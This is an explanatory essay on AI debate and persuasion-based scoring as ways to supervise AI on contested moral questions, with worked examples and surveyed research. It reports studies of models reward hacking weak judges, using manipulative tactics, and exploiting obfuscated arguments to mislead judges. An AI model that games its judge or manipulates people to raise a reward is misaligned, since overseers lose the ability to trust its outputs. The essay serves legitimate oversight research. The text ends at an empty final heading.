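# Can AI be supervised on contested moral questions by rewarding arguments that change minds?

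## What persuasion-based scoring is and how it is calculated

Persuasion-based scoring means grading an argument, or the AI system that made it, by how much it changes listeners' beliefs. The idea belongs to research on scalable oversight, the problem of supervising AI systems whose work people cannot easily check. Some public debating series use the same approach, polling their audience before and after the speeches and giving the prize to the side that gained more support. The method requires measuring a listener's opinion twice, but it does not require anyone to know which opinion is correct. That makes it a natural candidate for contested moral questions, meaning questions about what is right or permissible on which informed people disagree and which no agreed test can settle.

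### The missing answer key

Developers train large language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, partly by reinforcement learning. The model produces an answer, the answer is given a numerical reward, and the training procedure adjusts the model to make high-reward answers more likely. For some tasks, the reward is easy to calculate. For example, a program can compare the last line of a maths solution with a reference answer and assign 1 for a match and 0 otherwise. Researchers call an independently known correct answer the ground truth.

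No reference answer exists for whether a doctor may lie to comfort a dying patient. *Consistency Is Not Validity* (De Kuthy Meurers, Parisi and Bohnet, 2026) describes this as an obstacle to training models on moral argument, because no rule-based program can verify an ethical justification. *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF* (Kenton, Janzer and colleagues, 2026) also lists value judgements and trade-offs as tasks without reference answers. Training usually relies instead on a judge, either a person or a second model, whose assessment of the answer determines the reward.

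Judges make mistakes, and a model in training learns to exploit them and neglects the task, which is called reward hacking. Kenton and colleagues could observe this because they used maths problems and kept the reference answers to check the solutions. When a single model wrote solutions for a weaker AI judge, its reward kept rising while the share of correct solutions fell. On a moral question, with no reference answers to check against, an observer would see only the rising reward.

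A change of mind is one candidate for a better signal. A judge's bare verdict mixes what the judge already thought with whatever the argument contributed, and subtracting the earlier opinion from the later one removes the first part. The hope, which goes back to the original argument for AI debate, is that sound arguments move people more dependably than unsound ones. (Whether a moral opinion can be correct at all is a further matter.)

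Arguments can also be rewarded for their judged quality, regardless of whom they convince. De Kuthy Meurers and colleagues took 156 dilemmas from classic literature, had a model write eight arguments on each prompt, and used the same model to compare the arguments in pairs and reward the better ones. Training made the model more consistent on highly ambiguous moral scenarios, where swapping the order of the two options reversed its verdict in 6.6% of cases, down from 14.3%. But it barely changed how often the model sided with the narrator. Given everyday advice posts with each side's account of the same quarrel, the model endorsed whichever party was telling the story 44.0% of the time, compared with 45.3% before training. A quality score is therefore also a proxy for good judgement, and a model can raise it without judging better.

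### Three uses of the same number

The change of mind can be used as a training reward for the model that produced it. *Understanding and Reducing Misalignment in Persuasion Optimization* (Wei, Desai and colleagues, 2026) cast one model as prosecutor and another as juror in historical cases from the Old Bailey, London's central criminal court. The prosecutor's reward was the juror's final probability of conviction minus the starting probability, plus a small bonus for correct formatting. A reward like this is outcome-only because it depends on the belief shift, regardless of how the model produced it.

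Developers also use changes of mind to test a finished model. *Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation* (Akbulut, Elasmar and colleagues, 2026) reports nine studies with 10,101 people in Britain, the United States and India. Participants gave their view on a scale from 0 to 100, then either talked with Google's Gemini 3 Pro or read a set of information cards, and gave their view again. The researchers used the results to measure how persuasive the model was, not to train it.

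The remaining use is in public deliberation, where arguments or sides are ranked by the minds they change, for the benefit of other people. Open to Debate's *What Is The Oxford-Style Debate Format?* describes an American debate series in which the audience votes before and after each debate, and the side with the larger gain wins. On Reddit's ChangeMyView forum, a poster awards a "delta" to a reply that changed their mind. Neither system requires an AI to take part.

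A flaw in the measure does more harm in training than in testing. In a test, the developer gets a wrong score. During training, the flaw shapes the model itself, because thousands of small adjustments all push the model towards whatever raises the score. Public ranking falls between the two, since speakers and writers notice what wins and adapt, though more slowly than an optimiser does.

### Debate and consultancy

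In a debate, two AI systems argue opposite sides before a judge, and only one can win. OpenAI's *AI safety via debate* (2018) proposed this format to obtain a training signal for goals too complex to check directly, and listed value-laden questions among the things still to test. *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers* (Khan, Hughes and colleagues, 2024) used a version that has become a common template. The debaters write three rounds of arguments. In each round they write simultaneously and see only the earlier rounds. The judge then reads the transcript and picks an answer.

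It matters that the debaters write simultaneously. *AI Debaters are More Persuasive* (Carro, Mester and colleagues, 2025) also tested debates in which they took turns, and the AI judge favoured the second speaker in nearly every pairing of models.

In consultancy, the comparison format, one AI argues for one answer and the judge may question it, but no opponent responds. Experimenters usually have the consultant defend each of the two answers in turn, so that the judge cannot succeed just by believing it. *Human-LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* (2026) points out that people are already in a consultancy outside experiments when they decide whether to accept a single model's answer.

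Most experiments with these formats use questions with known answers and report how often the judge gets them right. Carro and colleagues ran both formats on 145 moral and other subjective questions, such as whether a scientist should continue work that the military will probably use for mass destruction. Because these questions had no correct answers to check the judge against, they could report who won but not how accurate the judge was.

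### Persuasion and manipulation

Akbulut and colleagues define persuasion as any influence aimed at changing a person's beliefs or behaviour. They separate rational persuasion from manipulation by how the influence works. Rational persuasion offers facts, reasons and evidence, is open about its goal, and succeeds only if the listener examines the case and finds it sound. Manipulation deceives people or bypasses their reasoning, for instance by playing on fear or inventing a deadline. Under this definition, manipulation can lead someone to a true belief, and an honest person who is mistaken can rationally persuade others of something false.

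Ratings taken before and after a conversation don't show how a model changed someone's mind, so checking for manipulation requires reading what the model wrote. In studies of public policy topics, Gemini used at least one manipulative tactic in 30.3% of its responses when instructed to use such tactics, and in 8.8% when given only a goal to argue for and an instruction not to deceive. The two versions did not differ significantly in how many people's views they shifted.

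### Belief shift, conversion rate, win rate and final vote

Belief shift is the simplest of the scores:

belief shift = belief after the argument − belief before it

Wei and colleagues measure belief as a probability between 0 and 1, so a juror who starts at 0.1 and ends at 0.6 has shifted by +0.5 towards conviction. The starting point limits the score: a prosecutor can gain at most 0.5 from their "neutral" juror, who starts at 0.5, but up to 0.9 from their "stubborn" juror, who starts at 0.1. Averaging over a group hides individual shifts, because one person's move up cancels another's move down.

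Conversion rate counts people who crossed over:

conversion rate = people who opposed the position before and support it after ÷ all who opposed it before

The "belief flip" that Akbulut and colleagues report is close to this. It counts participants who began on the opposite side of 50 from the model's goal and finished on the goal's side. A move from 49 to 51 therefore counts as a flip but a move from 60 to 90 does not, which is why they track the strengthening of existing beliefs separately.

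Economists have a causal relative of the conversion rate. Jun and Lee (2018), in *Identifying the Effect of Persuasion*, define the persuasion rate as the share of people who take an action after exposure to a message, among those who would not have taken it without the message:

persuasion rate = P(acts if exposed | would not act if unexposed)

The condition removes "preaching to the converted". It also concerns what people would have believed without the argument rather than what they believed before it. These can differ because people who answer the same question twice may change their answer after thinking it over or reading the news in between. Separating those changes from the argument's effect requires a comparison group that never heard the argument. Dividing by the number of people still open to persuasion also matters. *Learning the Effect of Persuasion via Difference-In-Differences*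 (2024) explains that a message can have a small average effect either because it convinced few of the people it might have convinced, or because there were few such people to begin with.

Win rate comes from contests with a judge:

win rate = contests in which the judge picks the debater's answer ÷ all contests

Some answers are easier to defend than others, so Khan and colleagues have each debater argue both sides, and they average its two win rates. A debater whose average exceeds one half is the more persuasive. To turn the win rate into a reward, Kenton and colleagues poll their AI judge eight times on each exchange and give each model its share of the votes. If six votes go to the model that wrote the solution, it receives 0.75 and its critic receives 0.25.

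The win rate does not record what the judge thought before the debate. In the moral debates that Carro and colleagues staged with simultaneous arguments, the judge chose the same side of a given question in 84.5% of repeated trials, whichever models were arguing. They infer that the judge's prior beliefs strongly influenced the verdicts. Having the debaters swap sides cancels this effect when comparing two debaters, but it does not help show which position deserves to win, which is the aim in supervising an AI on a moral question. One remedy is to ask for the judge's opinion before the debate as well as after it. Carro, Mester and colleagues (2026), in *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*, had each judge state an answer and a confidence from 0 to 100 both times.

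The final vote is the number of people who support each side at the end. Subtracting the number at the start gives the net swing, which measures belief shift in votes. Staged debates usually use net swing to decide the winner. John Donvan, the moderator of Intelligence Squared U.S., told Slate (2015) that the side whose numbers changed most in percentage points wins. The Soho Forum, another debating series, also declares the side that gains the most votes the winner, according to Epstein in *Note from Gene Epstein About the Voting Results*.

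### One audience, two winners

Suppose 200 people attend a debate on paying people to donate a kidney. Beforehand, 60 support payment, 120 oppose it and 20 are undecided. During the debate, 18 opponents become supporters and 12 supporters become opponents. Of the undecided, 12 become supporters and 8 become opponents. There are now 60 − 12 + 18 + 12 = 78 supporters and 120 − 18 + 12 + 8 = 122 opponents.

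| Rule | Supporting side | Opposing side | Winner |
|---|---|---|---|
| Final vote | 78 | 122 | Opposing |
| Net swing | +18 | +2 | Supporting |
| Conversion rate | 18/120 = 15% | 12/60 = 20% | Opposing |
| Share of undecided won | 12/20 = 60% | 8/20 = 40% | Supporting |

Every row is correct and describes the same evening. The other scores each agree with one of the rows. If each member of the audience counts as a judge, the supporting side has a win rate of 39%, the same as its share of the final vote. If a supporter scores 1, an undecided person 0.5 and an opponent 0, average belief moves from 0.35 to 0.39, a small shift towards the supporting side.

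The totals alone would not have been enough to fill in the table. Fifty people, a quarter of the audience, changed position, but the supporting side's net gain is only 9 percentage points. Open to Debate confuses the two when it describes a rise from 45% to 61% for one side as 16 percent of the audience changing their minds, because 16 percent is only the minimum share who did.

A shortcut from the economics of persuasion gives the wrong answer for a similar reason. Jun and Lee show that if a message drives nobody away, its persuasion rate equals the gain in support divided by the share who did not support the position at first. If we use the first vote to estimate what people would have thought without the debate, the shortcut gives 18/140, about 13%, for the supporting side and 2/80, or 2.5%, for the opposing side. But people moved both ways. Tracking individuals shows that 30 of the 140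 initial non-supporters became supporters, about 21%, and 20 of the 80 initial non-opponents became opponents, 25%, so the opposing side had the higher rate.

Real audiences sometimes produce such splits. *Winning a Debate*, an analysis of 88 Intelligence Squared debates, compares net swing with a stricter rule, under which a side must win over a larger share of the undecided and a larger share of its opponents. The two rules produced opposite winners in six debates, including a 2018 debate on the motion that safe spaces are dangerous. The side in favour converted 44% of its opponents, lost 26% of its own supporters and did better among the undecided. Its overall share still fell by one point while the other side's rose by ten, because it had started with 57% of the room and had fewer people left to win over.

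A side's starting popularity affects its score under all of these rules. Scoring by the final vote plainly favours the side that began ahead. Scoring by net swing tends to favour the side that began behind. In the seven Intelligence Squared debates where the side in favour began with 60% or more, it won only once. The economist Bryan Caplan complains in *Krikorian-Caplan Debate Results* that a debater defending a position nobody holds at first cannot lose. Strictly, that is true only if nobody is undecided, since the other side could otherwise gain more, but the bias exists. Counting proportions does not remove the effect of starting popularity. Under the stricter rule in *Winning a Debate*, sides that began with at least half the room nearly always won. This may be because a few converts make up a large percentage of a small opposition, or because those sides were popular for having the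 better arguments.

On a factual question, we could choose between the scoring rules by checking each rule's winners against the ground truth, but a moral question allows no such check, so whoever picks the rule partly decides the result. An AI trained on the kidney debate would learn to argue against payment if it were rewarded for the final vote or the conversion rate, and for payment if it were rewarded for the net swing.

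## The case for letting contests of argument supervise AI

Supporters of debate trust a change of mind when a capable opponent has had the chance to prevent it, and put little weight on it otherwise. Geoffrey Irving, Paul Christiano and Dario Amodei made the original case in OpenAI's 2018 proposal. They hoped that two equally able systems, by arguing against each other, would do most of the checking that people could not do unaided.

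### The debate game

In the 2018 version, two agents each answer the question, then take turns making short statements for their own answer or against the other's. A human judge rewards the agent that gave the most true and useful information. The game is zero-sum, so one agent's gain is the other's loss.

Once trained, the system can give its answer without arguing for it. If training has worked, it has learned to choose answers it could defend against an equally skilled opponent.

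Suppose someone asks two agents where to go on holiday, and one answers Alaska and the other Bali. The first objects that the person's passport won't arrive in time for Bali, and the second replies that an expedited service takes only two weeks. If the first has no reply, Bali wins. The judge can decide this without knowing anything about passport services beforehand or hearing about prices or the weather. A short debate can stand in for a much longer one because a skilled agent would lead with its strongest objection. The first agent's defeat over the passport is therefore evidence that its other objections would have failed too.

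The case rests on a claim by Irving and his colleagues at OpenAI that, in a contest of argument, "it is harder to lie than to refute a lie". A liar has to keep a story consistent with everything the judge might check, while the opponent needs to find only one inconsistency. The researchers illustrated this with a game in which two players see a photograph of a cat or a dog and the judge does not. Each player can reveal a single pixel. If the honest player points out the cat's green eye, the liar may call it a blade of grass. The honest player then asks why there is no green above or below it. Each new lie commits the liar to further claims about the picture, until the dispute comes down to one pixel. The honest player usually won when the researchers tried this informally, and also had the advantage in a small automated version with handwritten digits.

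If lies lose, an agent trained only to win will learn to tell the truth. Several of the rules are meant to make lies lose. The agents choose their own answers and may both give the same one, so neither has to defend a false answer. An agent can win by exposing one misleading claim, even if the opponent's other points sound convincing. Statements are short, which limits how much any one of them can manipulate the judge before the other agent can expose the attempt.

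### Settling an argument too long to read

The theory behind the proposal comes from computational complexity, the study of how much time and memory problems require. Many problems, such as sudoku, are hard to solve but have solutions that are easy to check. A judge can settle these with one adviser, who supplies the solution. If a second adviser argues against the first, the judge can settle every problem in a class called PSPACE, which contains all the problems a computer could solve with a reasonable amount of memory, even if the calculation took longer than the age of the universe.

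Counting prime numbers shows how this works. In this example, Alice states how many primes there are below a billion, and Bob says she is wrong. The judge cannot count them all, so Alice must split the range in half and give a count for each half. The judge checks that the two counts add up to her total. If the total is false, at least one of the two counts must be false, and Bob picks that half. Alice then splits that half, and so on. After about thirty rounds they are arguing about a single number, and the judge can check whether it is prime. If Alice's total was correct, she can give true counts in every round and Bob cannot find an error. The honest debater can therefore win in either role, and the judge has to follow only about thirty small steps instead of checking a billion numbers.

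The board game Go offers a less mathematical comparison. An amateur cannot tell whether a professional's move is good, but can check that both players follow the rules, count the score at the end, and conclude that the winner is probably the stronger player.

OpenAI's researchers offered these results as analogies, since no practical system can solve every problem in PSPACE. The theory was also impractical because the honest debater might need an exponential number of steps to work out the right reply, a number that multiplies with each small increase in the size of the problem. *Scalable AI Safety via Doubly-Efficient Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras, 2023) introduces rules under which an honest debater can succeed with a polynomial number of steps, which grows far more slowly, even against a liar who uses exponentially many. Both results assume a judge who checks each small step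 correctly, so they don't show how well people would judge.

### Why the reward has two sides

*Adversarial Scalable Oversight for Truthfulness* (Bowman, 2023) describes a later version that researchers at New York University and Anthropic developed. The question has two possible answers, and each debater must defend one. The judge states a confidence level instead of just picking an answer. If the judge is 75% confident in answer A, debater A receives a small reward and debater B receives a small penalty.

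*Anthropic Fall 2023 Debate Progress Update* gives the exact rule for a version with an AI judge:

reward for A = judge's score for A − judge's score for B

reward for B = judge's score for B − judge's score for A

The scores are logits, the raw numbers that a language model computes before converting them to probabilities. With two possible answers, the difference between their logits is the natural logarithm of the odds. A judge who is 75% confident in A gives odds of three to one, so A receives about +1.1 and B about −1.1. If the judge remains at 50%, both receive zero.

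Rewarding a single persuader for shifting a judge's belief can encourage it to hide facts that an opponent in a debate would have reason to reveal. Suppose a judge is 40% confident that a doctor may lie to a particular dying patient. The persuader argues for the lie, leaves out that the patient had asked for the truth, and brings the judge to 70%. Its reward is 0.3, and the omission helped it. In a debate scored by belief shift, an opponent would gain by mentioning the request. If the judge then ended at 20%, down from 40%, the first debater would lose 0.2 and the opponent would gain 0.2.

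Subtracting the judge's earlier opinion from the reward makes little difference here. When the trainers assign the sides, neither debater can influence that opinion, so subtracting it doesn't change which arguments earn the most reward. The protection comes from having an opponent. Subtraction matters if the agents choose their own answers, as in the 2018 game, because they would then prefer positions with more room to gain support.

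Irving, Christiano and Amodei considered rewarding both agents for honest behaviour but thought it would make matters worse. Trainers have no independent measure of honesty, so two agents could collect the reward by agreeing on the same falsehood. Irving and his colleagues did see an advantage in graded scores over simple wins and losses. A debater who expects to lose a win-or-lose contest has good reason to gamble on a misleading claim that usually fails. If the size of the defeat also counts, such gambles lose more points than they gain on average.

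A member of Bowman's audience asked why the models should not argue for what they believe, as scientists do in peer review. Bowman answered that we can usually trust that people who volunteer for a side believe in it, but should not assume the same of an AI. He compared debate between AIs to a criminal trial, where everyone's motives are suspect. As a second safeguard, his version has the judge stay at 50% unless one side has made a fully satisfactory case, even if one side debated much better. The judge must check the evidence and the logic, because both debaters might overlook the same mistake.

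### Why the tests needed people and values

All of this depends on the judge, and computer experiments with digits could not show how well humans judge. In *AI Safety Needs Social Scientists* (2019), Irving and Amanda Askell argued that some human failures may appear only when people discuss value-laden questions in ordinary language, and that AI researchers should look for these failures without waiting for better models. They proposed experiments in which people played both the debaters and the judge.

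Irving and Askell were interested in values because they wanted AI systems to learn the answers people would give in reflective equilibrium, which means after learning everything relevant, thinking for as long as they liked and overcoming their biases. Asking people directly which of two actions is better tends to produce answers based on quick intuition, prejudice and ignorance of the facts. Debate was supposed to approximate that process of reflection, because asking people again in light of an argument might bring their answers closer to reflective equilibrium.

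Debate could also make answers worse. Irving and Askell described it as an amplifier. If a biased judge changes course when someone exposes the bias, debaters would help make the judge fairer. But if the judge enjoys hearing the bias confirmed, training would reward debaters for confirming it and produce more of the same. Irving and Askell suspected that debate improves answers above some threshold of judging ability and degrades them below it. They called this only an intuition, and nobody knew whether people are above the threshold.

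Moral questions have no answer key for scoring judges, so *AI Safety Needs Social Scientists* suggests using questions where part of the answer is known. In an earlier study, economists sent employers about 5,000 résumés, varying only whether the name sounded white or African American, and found that the name changed the chance of a reply. No one can say for certain which applicants deserved an interview, but most people agree that the name should not matter. An experimenter could stage debates over such résumés and see whether the effect of the name shrinks or grows.

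Irving and Askell's own informal trials showed that a simple misunderstanding can easily mislead a judge. In a debate on theoretical computer science, even the layperson who was present throughout believed the liar, because they had misunderstood the question. The honest debater didn't notice the misunderstanding and so didn't correct it. In the next debate, judges could ask questions, and all of them identified the honest side. Two debates are weak evidence, but they suggest that judges should be able to interrupt with questions.

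### Biased advocates and better judges

Psychology offers a more general reason to think that people might be good enough at judging arguments. Mercier and Sperber argue in *Why do humans reason?* (2011) that reasoning evolved mainly for exchanging arguments. People depend on information from others, who may be mistaken or dishonest. Listeners would be easy to exploit if they accepted everything, but would miss a great deal if they accepted only trusted sources. Arguments help both parties, because the listener can examine the reasons without trusting the speaker.

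On this theory, people should be poor at producing balanced arguments and fairly good at evaluating other people's arguments. A speaker who wants to convince someone has little use for arguments against their own position, but a listener benefits from telling good arguments from bad ones. Mercier, in *The Argumentative Theory* (2016), calls reasoners "biased and lazy" as producers of arguments and "objective and demanding" as evaluators.

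The best evidence comes from puzzles with a provable solution. In the Wason selection task, people see four cards with a letter on one side and a number on the other, and must decide which to turn over to test a rule such as "if there is a vowel on one side, there is an even number on the other". About 10% of people working alone get it right, but in experiments where people worked in groups the figure reached 80%. Mercier and Sperber note that most participants gave up their first answer only after someone had thoroughly convinced them it was wrong, rather than simply deferring to the cleverest group member. Mercier reports smaller gains from discussion in less clear-cut tasks, including medical diagnosis and forecasting.

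The theory suits AI debate well. One-sided advocacy does little harm if someone else argues the other side and a third party decides, and debate is set up this way. But Mercier and Sperber expect fair evaluation from people who have no opinion to defend and share an interest in the right answer. People who do have an opinion to defend treat opposing arguments as something to rebut, and few judges will come to euthanasia or abortion without an opinion. It also matters whether people can answer back. Mercier explains that people who read an argument alone often think of objections that nobody addresses, and may end up more convinced of their original view.

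Evidence on moral questions is thinner. *Reasoning about Moral and Political Topics*, a chapter of Mercier and Sperber's later book *The Enigma of Reason*, discusses children because adults' moral disputes have no agreed correct answer. Nine-year-olds heard about one boy who broke six cups by accident and another who broke one while trying to take sweets. Most thought the first boy was naughtier. When pairs who disagreed talked it over, they were five times more likely to end up blaming the second boy. That counts as the correct answer here because adults agree on it, so the study provides evidence about moral learning but much less about questions that divide adults.

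The chapter's main adult example is the campaign against the British slave trade. Abolitionists argued that the trade contradicted their audience's own beliefs about Christianity and English liberty, and Thomas Clarkson spent years collecting evidence of what happened on the ships. Parliament voted to abolish the trade in 1807. This is an impressive case of argument defeating a powerful economic interest, although Mercier and Sperber acknowledge that economics and international politics helped. The example was also chosen with hindsight, and the slave traders' own arguments had prevailed for a long time before the vote.

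The psychologist Jonathan Haidt doubts that arguments often change moral judgements. In one well-known study, he and his colleagues told people about a brother and sister who secretly have sex once, with contraception and no ill effects. Participants gave nine reasons on average why this was wrong. The experimenter rebutted every one, and most participants kept their view. *Reasoning about Moral and Political Topics* replies that an intuition can be sensible even if the person who has it cannot put it into words, and that most moral beliefs are easier to change than feelings about incest. The reply is plausible, but it weakens the case for debate as a scoring method, because if judges may reasonably resist an argument they cannot answer, their failure to change their minds is little evidence of the argument's quality. *The power of moral arguments* (Mercier, Castelain and colleagues, 2017)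 reports three studies. One found that arguments could change even some emotionally charged moral judgements, but the other two found no consistent effect of discussion.

### What moral questions would require

Irving, Christiano and Amodei said that one could trust debate on questions about cats and dogs and still doubt it on complex moral questions. They worried in particular that judges might not give up moral sentiments that were wrong to begin with. People tend to accept arguments whose conclusions they already believe, and the opposing AI's best reply may depend on a premise that both AIs accept but the judge rejects. Better instructions or panels of judges might reduce the problem, but a majority vote helps only if the judges make different mistakes, and people in the same society often share their moral mistakes.

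Debate also needs something that can settle the dispute, such as a pixel when the dispute is about a photograph or a number when it is about primes. Some moral disputes can be settled in a similar way, by establishing whether the patient asked for the truth or by exposing a contradiction in the judge's beliefs. Others depend on whether a comforting lie wrongs a person who would never discover it. The judge can then consult only their own intuition, and another judge may have the opposite one. To call either verdict correct, we need a standard beyond the judge's present opinion. Reflective equilibrium is meant to supply one, but Irving and Askell expect people and cultures to keep disagreeing even after reaching it.

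Moral questions often require weighing several considerations, too. The short form of debate works because one exposed flaw can decide the matter. In the doctor's case, even after a claim about the family's wishes is refuted, the judge must still weigh the patient's comfort and the value of trust. OpenAI's proposal has one debater summarise all the considerations and lets the other attack any part of the summary. This works perfectly if the considerations simply add up, but OpenAI's researchers were unsure what happens otherwise. A related condition is that, by the end of a debate, further statements should no longer swing the judge from side to side. An experimenter can test this without an answer key by asking for the judge's opinion after each turn, though a settled opinion may still be mistaken.

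In Bowman's plan, judges practise extensively on questions with known answers, then move to harder subjects where nobody can correct them. He called it a big open question whether this training would transfer, even for factual subjects, to which he limited his aims. He also accepted that the method fails if human judgement has deep blind spots that practice cannot remove. *Dodging systematic human errors in scalable oversight* states more formally that where people are systematically wrong about a question, the procedure must reach the answer through other questions that they get right. For a moral error, that means finding sound convictions the same judge holds that count against it, as the abolitionists did.

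The alignment team of the UK's AI Security Institute still regards debate as promising. Its summary of *An alignment safety case sketch based on debate* (2025) lists things the method needs, including good human input, guarantees that training explores enough possible arguments, and a solution to "obfuscated arguments", long arguments with a flaw that neither debater can find.

Supporters do not need debate to settle every moral question. Bowman would accept many undecided debates as long as the confident verdicts were right. Irving and Askell would have an AI recognise when a decision depends on a disagreement between people, then either choose an action that is reasonable to all sides or wait for further human deliberation. They admit that waiting is sometimes impossible, as when a car's brakes fail and the driver has to swerve left or right.

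## The case that rewarding changed minds rewards manipulation

An argument can change a judge's mind through good reasons or through manipulation, and the judge's belief may shift by the same amount either way. Critics of persuasion-based scoring conclude that it will reward manipulation even if nobody intends it to, because trainers keep the highest-scoring arguments and some of those will owe their scores to manipulation. In *Debate update*, a 2020 report on experiments with human debaters, Barnes and Christiano expect that without ground truth almost any incentive will favour "the answer that sounds plausible to human supervisors".

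### Choosing the best of a hundred arguments

Suppose an AI writes 100 arguments and its trainers keep the one that moves the judge most. Each argument's score has two parts:

score = Q + M

Q is the argument's quality, meaning how good its reasons are. M is its manipulative force, meaning how far it moves the judge by other means. Both follow a normal (bell-shaped) distribution across arguments and are measured from their averages. Q has a variance of 1, so a Q of 1 means one standard deviation better than the average argument.

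The highest of 100 random draws from a normal curve lies, on average, about 2.508 standard deviations above the mean. The winning score is therefore about 2.508 times the standard deviation (SD) of the scores. To find how much of that lead is quality, we need the covariance of Q with the score, which measures how far the two rise and fall together:

winner's expected Q = 2.508 × Cov(Q, score) ÷ SD(score)

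Cov(Q, score) = Var(Q) + Cov(Q, M)

Var(score) = Var(Q) + Var(M) + 2 × Cov(Q, M)

The covariance of Q and M is their correlation multiplied by both standard deviations. Four sets of assumptions give very different winners:

| Variance of M | Correlation of Q and M | Cov(Q, score) | SD of score | Winner's expected Q |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 1 | 1.41 | 1.77 |
| 4 | 0 | 1 | 2.24 | 1.12 |
| 4 | −0.5 | 0 | 1.73 | 0 |
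| 4 | −0.8 | −0.6 | 1.34 | −1.12 |

In the first row, quality and manipulation are independent and vary equally. The winner scores about 3.55, and half of that, about 1.78, is quality. If the trainers could see Q directly, they would have got 2.51, so they lose some quality but still get a very good argument.

Manipulation varies more in the second row, so only a fifth of the score's variance comes from Q. As a result, the winning score rises to 5.61 while the winner's quality falls. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (Gao, Schulman and Hilton, 2022) gives the general rule: when the goal and the noise are independent normal variables, selecting for a high score raises each in proportion to its variance.

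In the third row, better arguments tend to be less manipulative. The covariance of Q and M is −0.5 × 1 × 2 = −1, which cancels the variance of Q. The score then carries no information about quality, and the winner is on average no better than an argument picked at random. In the last row the covariance is −1.6, so higher-scoring arguments tend to be worse, and the trainers would have done better to pick at random. Choosing from more arguments makes this worse. With 1,000 arguments, the winner's expected Q falls to −1.45 in the last row, though it rises to 2.29 in the first.

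A negative correlation is plausible, since debaters with weak cases have more reason to rely on tricks. But it could also be positive, if people who understand a subject well speak about it more movingly. With a correlation of +0.5 and the same variance of 4, the winner's expected Q would be 1.90, higher than in any row of the table.

The harmful cases also require manipulation to vary more than quality. Selection turns harmful only when the correlation between the two falls below −SD(Q) ÷ SD(M). That threshold is −0.5 here, but if quality varied more than manipulation, it would be below −1, which no correlation can reach. *The Strong, Weak and Benign Goodhart's law* (Majka and El-Mhamdi, 2025) studies the same model with correlated parts and shows that raising the score keeps raising the goal, but it assumes that the goal has the larger variance, which rules out the last two rows.

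A trainer who knew the variances and the correlation could correct for them, and in the last row would choose the argument with the lowest score. But estimating them requires an independent measure of quality, which moral questions lack.

### What the calculation leaves out

Supporters of debate would object that the calculation leaves out an opponent. Suppose an opponent's reply halves every argument's manipulative force and leaves its quality intact. In the last row, the variance of M then falls from 4 to 1, the covariance changes from −1.6 to −0.8, and the winner's expected Q rises from −1.12 to 0.79. So even an imperfect rebuttal can make a harmful score useful. But trainers choose the opponent's replies by the same score, so those replies may be manipulative too.

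Some manipulation still works in debates. In *AI Safety via Debate is Compromised by Cognitive Biases* (Liu, Rashkovan and colleagues, 2026), 369 people judged debates about detective stories with known culprits. When one side presented the same story evidence differently, verdicts moved 8.6 percentage points towards that side, whether or not it was right. The researchers left the other side's speeches unchanged, so nobody could point out the tactic. A live opponent might have reduced the effect.

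Other omissions make the calculation too favorable to persuasion-based scoring. In the calculation, trainers choose from a fixed pool of arguments, but training changes the pool. An AI rewarded for a manipulative argument will write more like it, which can increase both the average and the spread of M. Experiments that train models to persuade can measure the size of this effect.

The normal curve is also a mild assumption, because it makes extreme values very rare. *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment* (2024) examines measures made up of a goal plus an error. If the errors are normal, the measure loses its connection to the goal only slowly as someone pushes it up. If they follow a power law, which makes extreme values much more common, the measure can become negatively correlated with the goal. Majka and El-Mhamdi construct a case in which the goal falls to its minimum.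 The equivalent in persuasion would be a few arguments that sway a judge many times more strongly than the rest. Under heavy selection, one of these would nearly always win.

Gao and colleagues saw a decline of this kind in 2022. They used a large AI model in place of human judges, trained smaller models to imitate its ratings, and selected answers by the smaller models' scores. As the selection became stricter, the large model's rating of the selected answers rose at first and then fell. Independent normal errors cannot produce that fall, so it must have had another cause. *Embedded Agency* (2019) lists four mechanisms by which a measure can fail under optimisation. The Q and M model describes the "regressional" one, which comes from an imperfect correlation and is probably the easiest to correct. In the "extremal" one, a system behaves well over the range people have tested and then changes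 sharply outside it, often without warning.

The model also treats quality as a single number that exists whether or not anyone can measure it. Some philosophers would deny this for contested moral questions, so they would reject the table's last column.

### Arguments too long to check

A false argument can also win without its speaker saying anything they know to be false. Barnes and Christiano discovered this while trying to make debate work with people. *Writeup*, by Barnes, Christiano and colleagues, describes the earlier stage of that work, in which debaters argued about physics puzzles, such as what happens to the water level when an ice cube with an air bubble in it melts. The researchers wanted judges to find the right answer more than 90% of the time after at most ten minutes with the debate. In free-form debates, dishonest debaters avoided questions and steered attention away from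 their weak points. The researchers therefore made the debaters narrow the dispute to one claim at a time, and let each debater question an earlier "copy" of the other to expose inconsistencies.

These rules helped, but they did not defeat obfuscated arguments, in which both debaters know the conclusion is wrong but neither can find the flaw.

Barnes and Christiano illustrate the problem with RSA-2048, a 617-digit number. A fast test shows that it has prime factors, but the debaters cannot find them. The dishonest debater says it has none, picks some number X, and claims that there is no factor below X and none above it. At least one of these claims must be false, but the opponent would have to factor the number to know which. Bob could always tell which half of the range contained the error when he and Alice argued about how many primes there are below a billion, but here the opponent can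 only guess, and after a few more splits almost every claim that anyone checks will be true.

The honest debater relies on a proof that the fast test works, and that proof also has several steps. The dishonest debater can reply that one of those steps must be wrong without saying which. The judge then faces two complicated arguments, with each debater claiming that the other's contains an error but not identifying it. Barnes and Christiano accept that a judge could probably tell these two arguments apart, because searching for factors is an obviously hard way to settle the question. But they constructed obfuscated arguments for all the physics questions they were studying, and found no feature that reliably distinguished those arguments from honest ones.

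Suppose an argument has 100 steps and needs all of them. If one step is flawed, someone who checks a single step at random has a 1% chance of finding the flaw. Requiring each step to be very probable doesn't solve the problem, because 100 independent steps that are each 99% likely have only a 37% chance of all being true. In some of Barnes and Christiano's honest arguments, the judge had to be at least 99% confident about individual claims for the right side to win.

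Long moral arguments have the same weakness. A case for paying kidney donors might depend on the effect on waiting lists, the pressure on poor sellers, what counts as consent and a comparison with dangerous jobs, each of which depends on further claims. An opponent may be sure the conclusion is wrong but unable to say where the argument fails, like Haidt's participants who kept their view about incest after losing every exchange. If judges accept whatever the opponent can't refute, such arguments will shift their beliefs a lot, but if they discount every long argument, they will reject sound ones too.

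Barnes and Christiano conclude that we can trust an argument only if it is small enough for us to find a single flaw in it, or robust enough that a few flaws would not overturn it. They believe that many important decisions cannot be justified by either kind of argument.

### The prover-estimator reply

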